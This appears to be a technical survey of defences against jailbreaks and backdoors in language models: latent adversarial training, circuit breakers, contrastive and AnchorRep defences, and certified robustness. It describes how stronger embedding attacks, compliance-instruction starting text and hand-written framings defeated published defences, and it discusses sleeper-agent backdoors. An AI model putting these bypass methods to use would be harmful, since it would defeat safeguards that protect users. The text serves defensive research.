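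The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. The last column combines hidden-state perturbations with perturbations of the token embeddings.

| Attack | Original model (%) | Refusal training (%) | Refusal training under perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplied opening | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GCG after many examples of compliance | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

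The perturbations helped against every attack that still worked after refusal training, including PAIR, but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent. The judge may have overcounted the remaining failures, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers it marked as harmful were harmless. However, they also got past the defence with prompts they wrote by hand, such as one that presented a harmful question as interest in a history lesson.

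The comparison on Llama 3 doesn't separate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers from that of perturbing the embeddings. On Llama 2, perturbing only the embeddings already reduced PAIR's success from 17.7 to 3.0 per cent and GCG's from 16.8 to 1.9 per cent. Perturbing the hidden layers as well took about the same compute and gave the best average robustness, but there was little room left for improvement.

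The reduction in compute is much clearer in comparison with R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through Llama 2 as plain refusal training, while training with the combined perturbations needed 9 times as many and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. R2D2 therefore needed about 700 times as many passes as the combined perturbations, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours, probably because a GPU can test many candidate suffixes in parallel.

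### Backdoors and unlearning

A backdoor is harder to train away than an ordinary jailbreak, because the developer doesn't know which trigger to put in the training prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues used preference training on five models that answered harmfully whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. They trained with and without hidden-state perturbations meant to elicit harmful answers, and measured the results with a reward model that scores safe answers higher.

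One backdoored model's score with the trigger was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after training with perturbations. The weakest improvement was from −4.6 to 0.0, and that model scored 3.9 without the trigger, so some of the backdoor's effect probably remained. All five backdoors led to harmful answers, the behaviour the perturbations targeted, but a developer may not know what a real backdoor does. The results therefore don't fully support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they encounter a trigger.

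Perturbations also made unlearning more thorough. One common unlearning method raises the model's loss on the unwanted text. On Zephyr, this method lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 62.5 to 37.4 per cent, and adding perturbations lowered it to 26.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But someone who holds the weights can still recover much of the knowledge with a little retraining. After at most 20 rounds of training on the same two examples, accuracy rose to 63.0 per cent without perturbations and 55.4 per cent with them. Averaged over the unlearning methods and subjects tested, retraining recovered 75 per cent of the lost accuracy without perturbations and 60 per cent with them.

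### Training on more than one kind of harmful answer

A perturbation aimed at one fixed harmful answer may cover too little of what attackers do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, dispense with the target answer and look for many different ways to change the model's behaviour. They add a direction $v_k$ to the hidden states in an early layer and measure the average shift $c_k$ that it causes in a deeper one. They then adjust all the directions together to maximise

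$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C), \qquad C = [c_1, \ldots, c_K],$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $C$. This sum, the nuclear norm, rewards shifts that are both large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only 1.41 if they are identical. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under each of these directions and to answer harmless ones as before.

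Some of the learned directions made the model role-play, write code or switch languages. The table compares the resulting defence with older ones on Llama 3 8B. The first three columns give harm scores from 0 to 100. TAP is an attack similar to PAIR that explores a tree of rewrites.

| Training | GCG | TAP | Requests disguised as code | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
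| Targeted latent adversarial training | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Varied prompts with perturbation (DAT) | 3.3 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Many directions without a target | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

Targeted training barely helped against requests disguised as code, which suggests that perturbing hidden states around plain requests will not protect against every way of wording them. It also nearly quadrupled the refusal rate on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The new method did better on both tests, although part of its training data came from the same collection as the test of harmless questions, with no prompts in common.

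The variety of the directions seems to matter more than their number. On Qwen2.5, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512. However, none of the seven attacks in the main comparison changes vectors, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who can supply their own embeddings.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retrain a model so that, once it starts producing harmful text, its hidden states no longer support a coherent continuation. They don't simulate attacks during training, and they don't mainly try to make the model refuse more often. If the method worked for all harmful text, it would matter little how an attacker got the model to start producing it.

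The method compares a frozen copy of the model with the version in training. For the same text, let $h$ be a hidden state in the frozen copy and $h'$ the matching one in the new model. Harmful and harmless text have different losses:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0, \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|_2\|h'\|_2}\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h-h'\|_2 .$$

On harmful text, the rerouting loss turns the new hidden state until it is at right angles to the old one. If the old state were (3, 4), the loss would be 1 for a new state of (3, 4), 0.6 for (5, 0) and 0 for (4, −3). On harmless text, the retain loss keeps the hidden states where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually moves to equal weight on both.

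Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. In many of the harmful examples for Llama 3, they included the answer but left out the request, because the request would have activated the model's refusal instead of the states they wanted to change. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU.

The first evaluation looked excellent:

| Attack | Mistral 7B (%) | With circuit breakers (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | With circuit breakers (%) |
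|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Supplied opening | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimised embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Shifted hidden states | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |

The models' scores on a test of conversation hardly changed. The results for optimised embeddings were the most surprising, because this attack had no perturbation radius. The attacker could change the vectors without limit, yet apparently failed more than four times out of five.

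### The same models under a better attack

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) thought this unlikely and retested the published models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They kept the original code and judge but made three changes to the attack.

The original attack used plain gradient descent, which was very sensitive to the step size, so Schwinn and Geisler replaced it with signed steps of the same nominal size. They also started the search from a sentence telling the model to follow instructions. The original search started from the embeddings of a row of x's, and even when the model produced the desired opening, it went on to write more x's. The two changes required no extra computation and raised the success rate from 15.7 to 57.2 per cent on Mistral and from 9.6 to 51.7 per cent on Llama 3.

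Finally, they generated an answer after every five steps of the search, up to 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. The success rate was then 100 per cent on both models.

The results after the first two changes are the fairest comparison with the original ones, and they alone show that the first evaluation had greatly overstated how well the defence worked. The 100 per cent figure is less certain because the judge had 20 chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler checked a sample of 20 answers by hand and found only one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, so most of the successes were probably real. Of a sample of 20 answers that the judge had marked as harmless, three were harmful.

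They didn't retest the attack on hidden states, for which Zou and colleagues had used precomputed directions at a fixed strength. An attacker who varied the strength might well do better there too.

Schwinn and Geisler propose unconstrained embedding attacks as a sanity check. Such attacks normally succeed every time in other fields, such as image recognition, so a low success rate may mean that the attack was badly set up. They acknowledge that this may not fully hold for language models, but it is supported by the results of the unconstrained attacks described earlier, both on ordinary chatbots and on models trained with CAT or CAPO.

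In the first evaluation, the original attack failed on about a fifth of the requests even against Llama 3 without circuit breakers, so it was a poor test of the model with them.

### A contrastive defence and six attack settings

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, extended circuit breaking. Rerouting moves each harmful hidden state away from its old position without specifying where it should go. Their method also pulls the new harmful states together and pushes them away from the harmless ones. If $\bar{h}'$ is the average of the new harmful states in a batch and $d$ a measure of distance, the loss for a harmful state is

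$$\max\big(0,\; d(h', \bar{h}') - d(h', h) + m\big).$$

Simko and colleagues set the margin $m$ to 1,500, so the loss reaches zero only when a state is at least 1,500 further from its old position than from the average. A state 1,000 from its old position and 200 from the average would have a loss of 700. A similar loss keeps harmless states near their old positions and away from the harmful average.

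Simko and colleagues add an attack to one version of the defence. They insert a small linear module at a randomly chosen layer, train it to make the model produce harmful answers, and use the resulting hidden states as harder examples. This resembles latent adversarial training, except that the defence reshapes the hidden states instead of teaching the model a particular refusal.

They tested it with six settings of an embedding attack, varying the step size, the starting text and the point at which the search stopped. Two judges scored the answers, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT, a test designed to discount answers that comply but are useless. According to the StrongREJECT judge, no single setting succeeded on more than one of the 41 requests (2 per cent). In the next table, an attack on a request counts as successful if any of the six settings succeeded.

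| Defence on Llama 3 8B | HarmBench judge (%) | StrongREJECT judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend, a variant of circuit breaking | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Contrastive defence | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Contrastive defence with attack module | 75.6 | 4.9 |

The same defence stopped either 95 per cent of the attacks or only 24 per cent, depending on the judge. Simko and colleagues explain that the HarmBench judge tends to rely on the first words of an answer, even if the rest is nonsense. Circuit breaking and its successors are meant to make a model produce nonsense after a harmful opening, so this weakness matters far more when testing them than when testing ordinary refusals.

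*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the HarmBench judge marked 13 of 100 garbled answers as harmful. If the judge's errors were independent, a model that wrote only gibberish would have at least one answer marked harmful on 57 per cent of requests with six answers per request, and on 94 per cent with 20. The errors on one request are probably related, which would lower these figures.

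The public version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers went through all three evaluations, which makes it possible to compare the attacks directly:

| | First evaluation | Re-evaluation | Test with six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | plain gradient descent | signed steps | Adam, which adapts each step |
| Starting text | a row of x's | an instruction to comply | six different instructions |
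| HarmBench judge, one answer (%) | 9.6 | 51.7 | 27 to 54 |
| HarmBench judge, best of several (%) | not tested | 100 (of 20) | 90.2 (of 6) |
| StrongREJECT judge, one answer (%) | not tested | not tested | 0 to 12.2 |

Under the HarmBench judge, the two later tests agree well, and both contradict the first. The low figure for the contrastive defence therefore doesn't have the same flaw as the original figure for circuit breakers. The improved attack clearly worked, since it reached 100 per cent on the undefended model and could still make the defended model begin harmful answers. But it seldom produced an answer that the stricter judge rated harmful.

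That is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the harmful knowledge is inaccessible. The attack optimised only the opening of an answer, not the coherence of what followed. An adaptive attacker could use a longer target, or select vectors by the quality of the complete answer. Simko and colleagues warn that more settings or more attempts might raise the success rate. Their defence was also noticeably weaker on Mistral.

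### How to test a defence at this level

A tester should begin with the undefended model and improve the attack until it succeeds nearly every time. When attacking the defended model, it helps to record the attack's loss as well as the model's answers. If the loss stays high, the attack has failed to make even the target opening of the answer likely, and a different step size or starting text may fix that. If the loss is close to zero but the answers are harmless, the defence is taking effect after the opening, and the attack needs a better target.

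The choice of attack setting can reverse the ranking of two defences. Simko and colleagues found that one setting succeeded on 20 per cent of requests against RepBend and 2 per cent against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2 and 12 per cent respectively. Testers should try several settings and report the success rate both for one answer and for the best of several. They should also read a sample of the answers, especially when the defence works by making the model incoherent.

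The sanity check applies best to the opening of an answer, because an attacker with unlimited control over the vectors should almost always be able to make the model write a particular sentence. Whether the rest of the answer contains useful harmful details depends on what information the model retains, so a low usefulness score can be genuine.

### AnchorRep and attacks borrowed from other models

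An attacker who can't get the weights of a company's model may optimise a prompt on a public model and hope that it also works on the company's. Wertheizer and colleagues noticed that GCG suffixes transfer more often between related models whose hidden states have a similar structure. AnchorRep trains a model to differ from a frozen model, called the anchor, on harmful prompts.

Because the two models' vectors may have different lengths, the method compares relationships between prompts. For each model, let $K$ be a table of dot products between the hidden states of every pair of prompts, after subtracting the average hidden state. The similarity to be reduced is

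$$\operatorname{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_1)\operatorname{tr}(K_2K_2)}},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If both models treat the same prompts as alike, the value is close to 1. Further losses push harmful prompts towards a refusal direction and keep the model's behaviour on harmless prompts unchanged. Training used only 30 harmful prompts and no attacks.

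On Mistral, the success rate of suffixes from 20 models fell from about 36 to 1.1 per cent. The other four models also ended at or below 1.1 per cent, but they had started below 5 per cent, so most of the evidence comes from Mistral. The success rate of suffixes optimised for one request and reused on another also fell on Mistral, from 51.3 to 1.8 per cent. This supports the idea that attacks on different requests exploit something in common inside the model.

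Reducing the similarity may not be what stops the attacks. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed that part of the loss and kept the rest, none of the borrowed suffixes worked, but the model refused 32 percentage points more of the harmless borderline questions. In that experiment, the refusal direction and the other losses were enough to stop the attacks, and reducing the similarity mainly kept the model from refusing too much.

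The protection carried over only partly to attacks on the vectors. An embedding attack with full access to the defended weights succeeded 42 percentage points less often on Mistral and 28 points less often on Llama 3. On the two 14-billion-parameter models, the reduction was only 4 to 8 points, and the attack still succeeded 40 to 88 per cent of the time. Robustness to borrowed text attacks therefore poorly predicted robustness against an attacker who can set the vectors.

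Wertheizer and colleagues also measured how often defences garble answers to harmless questions that look suspicious. Their retrained version of circuit breakers garbled 77 per cent of these answers on Llama 3 and 22 per cent on Mistral, while AnchorRep garbled none. Standard tests can miss this problem because they check for refusal phrases. The 77 per cent figure may not apply to the original Llama 3 version, which used different layers and data, but the public Mistral version garbled 83 per cent, even more than the retrained one.

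### Which layer to perturb

The choice of layer affects both safety and usefulness. In AnchorRep, training at a quarter of the model's depth produced garbled answers, and training at five-eighths let up to 20 per cent of attacks on Llama 3 succeed. Only the middle layer worked on all five models. Casper and colleagues preferred an early layer, and Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from four layers than from one, so the best depth probably depends on the method.

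The most direct comparison of layers comes from radio communication. In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer that compresses sentences, sends them over a noisy radio channel and reconstructs them at the other end. The model isn't a chatbot and has no refusals to defend. They attacked it and trained it to resist attacks at three points: the embeddings, the output of the encoder's three layers, and the compressed signal. Every attack could change each number at the chosen point by up to 0.3.

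The table shows how two of the defences changed the quality of the reconstructed sentences, measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a defence, the score was about 0.71 under the embedding attack and 0.10 under the encoder attack.

| Perturbed in training | No attack | Embedding attack | Encoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | −0.086 | +0.149 | +0.615 |
| Encoder output | −0.26 | −0.444 | +0.537 |

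Training on perturbed embeddings protected the model against attacks on the encoder's output even better than training on perturbed encoder output did. Training on perturbed encoder output also made attacks on the embeddings much more damaging. A likely reason is that a perturbation at the embeddings passes through all the later layers, so training can adapt each of them to it, whereas the encoder never receives altered input when only its output is perturbed.

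A change of 0.3 doesn't have the same effect at every layer, which weakens the comparison. Slim and colleagues estimated the possible damage by multiplying the radius by the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, the same calculation that gave the largest change in a weighted sum earlier. It correctly predicted that the encoder attack would do the most harm and the attack on the compressed signal the least. The training perturbations at the encoder therefore had a much stronger effect than those at the embeddings, which may partly explain why that defence reduced quality so much even without an attack.

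A model trained against perturbations at both the embeddings and the encoder's output kept a similar gain against the encoder attack and lost much less under the embedding attack. Nobody has shown that chatbots follow the same pattern, but a developer who perturbs the hidden layers has good reason to keep perturbing the embeddings too. Sheshadri and colleagues did both in their jailbreak experiments.

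## What a guarantee about vectors says about words

When an attack fails against a defence, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a stated set of attacks by proving that none of them can change the model's output. The set can consist of vectors, such as every point within some distance of the original embeddings, or of texts, such as every sentence made by swapping words for synonyms. A certificate is therefore useful only to the extent that its set matches what attackers actually do.

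### A radius around one token

The toy model refuses when $2x - y$ is above 0, and token A, at (1.0, 0.2), scores 1.8. Moving a vector by a distance $r$ changes the score by at most $\sqrt5\,r$, because $\sqrt5$ is the length of the weight vector (2, −1). The model must therefore refuse everything closer to A than

$$\frac{1.8}{\sqrt5} \approx 0.80 .$$

This distance is A's certified radius. Token C, at (0.8, 0.9), is 0.73 from A, so the proof covers a swap from A to C even if nobody has run the model on C. Token D, at (−1.5, −0.5), is 2.60 away, so the proof does not cover it, and the model does answer it.

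The calculation doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. If C meant the opposite of A and D were a synonym of A, the certificate would guarantee the same response to A and C but not to D. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch between verified regions of vectors and real sentences the "embedding gap". In its experiments, regions built from reworded sentences were easier to verify than purely geometric ones and generalised better to new rewordings.

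### Enclosing the synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, defined the allowed attacks by a list of word substitutions instead of a radius. An attacker could replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review $10^{31}$ variants. For each word, they drew a box around the embeddings of its allowed replacements, spanning the lowest to highest values in every dimension. They then used interval bound propagation, which calculates the possible range of every number in a layer from the ranges in the layer before. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case that the final ranges allow, the model classifies every variant correctly. The guarantee also covers any embedding attack that stays inside the boxes.

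A box contains many points that match no word, and these can make the proof fail. Suppose A's only synonym is a new token E, at (0, −1), which scores 1.0. The toy model refuses both A and E, but the box around them has a corner at (0, 0.2), where the score is −0.2, so the certificate fails.

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used a tighter shape, the smallest one without dents that contains every variant with one substitution. For A and E, this shape is the line between them, where the score never falls below 1.0. To allow three substitutions, they scaled the shape to three times its size.

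Networks trained in the ordinary way almost never pass such a check. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1 per cent of reviews for a small convolutional network, which looks at short stretches of neighbouring words. They therefore trained the network to keep the worst case small. It then classified 74.2 per cent of reviews correctly with a certificate. Their attack lowered its accuracy only to 75.0 per cent, so the proof missed few of the reviews that could withstand every allowed change. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 per cent.

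Huang and colleagues showed how misleading a test without a proof can be. They allowed up to three typing errors in short sentences from film reviews. After adversarial training, a network classified 74.9 per cent of the sentences correctly under an attack called HotFlip, but only 25.8 per cent correctly under every possible combination of errors. A network trained for certification scored 73.1 per cent on both tests.

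Their work also confirms that distance is a poor guide to meaning. Synonyms often lie far apart in ordinary embeddings, so the shape that encloses them is large and the bounds are loose. They could certify up to 33.2 per cent more examples using embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.

Giving all similar words the same embedding would also merge words with opposite meanings, because similarity forms long chains. Jia and colleagues found that merging every chain would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

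### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds ignore how numbers in the same layer depend on one another. Suppose $x$ and $y$ each lie between 0 and 1. One layer computes $x + y$, which lies between 0 and 2, and $x - y$, which lies between −1 and 1. If the next layer adds these results, the sum is $2x$, which lies between 0 and 2. Adding the ranges instead gives −1 to 3, which is twice as wide. If every layer doubled the width in this way, the ranges would be about 4,000 times too wide after 12 layers.

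*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT for this reason. Newer methods track more of the dependencies, but in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* the bounds on BERT-tiny were still too loose to distinguish two of the model's attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights. This was true even at a radius of 0.002, which is too small to include any token swap. With regions built from sets of paraphrases, the bounds did distinguish the heads.

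Another approach limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, the most it can magnify a change in its input. In the toy model this constant is $\sqrt5$. The constants of successive layers multiply, so the guarantee again becomes very pessimistic in a deep network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) adds that strict limits keep attention from concentrating on a few positions, which it must do for precise, rule-like tasks.

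### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids calculations inside the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the classifier's most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every dimension, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

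can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. In the toy model with $\sigma = 0.5$, about 94.6 per cent of noisy copies of A lead to a refusal, and the formula gives 0.80 again. The two methods agree because the boundary is straight.

For a real model, the operator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, used 100,000 noisy copies of each text to get certificates with 99.9 per cent confidence. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) considers sample counts of this order impractical for large models and studies how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer. RESTA, which Hase and colleagues describe only as "analogous to randomized smoothing", uses ten copies. Even if all ten gave the same prediction, the certified radius at 99.9 per cent confidence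 would be $0.003\sigma$.

Text-CRS covers four ways of changing a text. It handles synonym substitution by swapping words at random, favouring the closest ones. It handles reordering by shuffling words and deletion by dropping them. Insertion is harder because a new word shifts all the later ones, so Text-CRS shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings.

Across the four operations, three collections of texts and two kinds of classifier, the best certified accuracy averaged 90.2 per cent, close to the 91.2 per cent accuracy of ordinary classifiers. The certified figure apparently counts certificates of any size, and it falls as the required radius grows. Zhang and colleagues also translated the radius into words. On BERT, a radius of 2 covered about 53 per cent of random insertions from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11 per cent of those from its 50 nearest.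 An attacker can insert words from much further away. Shuffling a text is acceptable when a classifier sorts news by subject, but it would ruin most requests to a chatbot.

### Certificates stated in words

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, put the noise into the text itself. Their method replaces each word with a random choice from a list of up to 100 similar words, classifies many such versions and takes a vote. If a word and its synonym have nearly the same list, swapping them hardly affects the vote. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its list that word $i$ has in common with any of its synonyms. Even if an attacker swaps every word, no label's probability can change by more than

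$$1 - \prod_i q_i .$$

The certificate holds if the winning label leads by more than twice this amount. For example, if ten words have $q_i = 0.95$ and the rest have $q_i = 1$, the probabilities can change by at most 0.40, so the lead has to exceed 0.80.

This proof uses only the classifier's outputs, so it holds for networks of any depth. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35 per cent of IMDB film reviews with BERT, while an attack on an ordinary BERT classifier lowered its accuracy from 91 to 20.1 per cent. The certificate covers only swaps from the synonym table, so it doesn't apply if the attacker adds a word or alters the vectors.

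*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) deals with added text, which is what GCG produces. Its defence, erase-and-check, deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, up to a limit of $d$ tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the defence rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has appended at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the plain request.

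With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covered 92 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and 97 per cent of harmless prompts passed when the limit was 20 tokens. With a small classifier trained as the filter, it covered all 120 harmful test requests.

The certificate doesn't depend on what the deleted positions contain. In principle, it would hold even if an attacker appended arbitrary vectors to a typed request, because deleting those positions leaves the request intact. It would not help if the attacker altered the request's own vectors.

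Erase-and-check can also handle insertions elsewhere, but it needs many more checks. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a limit of 20, deleting from the end takes 21 checks, deleting every continuous block takes about 1,800, and deleting every set of scattered tokens takes more than $10^{20}$. More checks also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt.

### Certificates for language models in 2025 and 2026

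Recent work has extended smoothing to much larger models, but the certified changes remain small. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified detectors that decide whether a prompt is harmful, by replacing tokens at random and averaging the detector's verdicts. With GPT-4o as the detector, the verdict on AdvBench requests was guaranteed to hold against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. With Llama 3 8B, it was guaranteed to hold against 6.41 replaced tokens within a reserved stretch at the end. This second guarantee does not cover appended suffixes of arbitrary length.

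The same defences can look far stronger when tested with attacks. Chen and colleagues improved GCG until it defeated a perplexity filter on every request they tried, but with a suffix of 20 tokens the attack failed at least 80 per cent of the time against chatbots protected by random token changes. They don't take these failures as evidence of real robustness, because randomness makes successful suffixes harder to find without removing them.

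Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete tokens at random from the user's part of the prompt and combine the results from many copies. The guarantee depends on most copies containing no altered tokens. If each copy keeps 10 of 50 tokens and an attacker has altered three, 50.4 per cent of the copies contain none of the altered tokens. If all the copies would have agreed without the attack, the majority result does not change. With four altered tokens, the share falls to 39.7 per cent and the guarantee no longer holds.

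Cheng and colleagues also train the model to cope with missing words, since a prompt without most of its words is hard to understand. In tests on Llama 3, the success rate of gradient attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent. The proof itself covers only a limited number of altered tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) also smooths large language models, but over synonyms, which it takes from the WordNet dictionary and filters by how similar their embeddings are.

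Certificates for inserted and deleted characters still apply only to small models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual distances between vectors don't carry over directly to text, and describes edit distance as an alternative. Edit distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) used it to certify convolutional classifiers in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. On news articles, they certified 38.8 per cent of the answers as correct under any single character edit and 13.9 per cent under any two.

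### Larger sets and paraphrases

Better proofs could raise these numbers, but a larger set isn't always desirable. "How do I build a bomb" and "How do I build a shed" differ by one word. A detector certified to flag the first request after any single-word replacement must also flag the second, even though it is harmless. Counting changed words therefore has the same fault as measuring distances between vectors, since neither reliably shows how much the meaning has changed.

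A synonym list avoids the problem with the shed, but it leaves out paraphrases, which can change a request's length, word order and nearly all its words. Erase-and-check has a similar gap, because a role-play prompt may contain no added part whose removal would reveal a plain request. When Pratap and colleagues tested the defence on such prompts, the attacks succeeded exactly as often no matter how many tokens it erased. Certifying a model against paraphrase would first require defining which texts count as the same request, which is much harder than writing a synonym table or setting a limit on deleted tokens.
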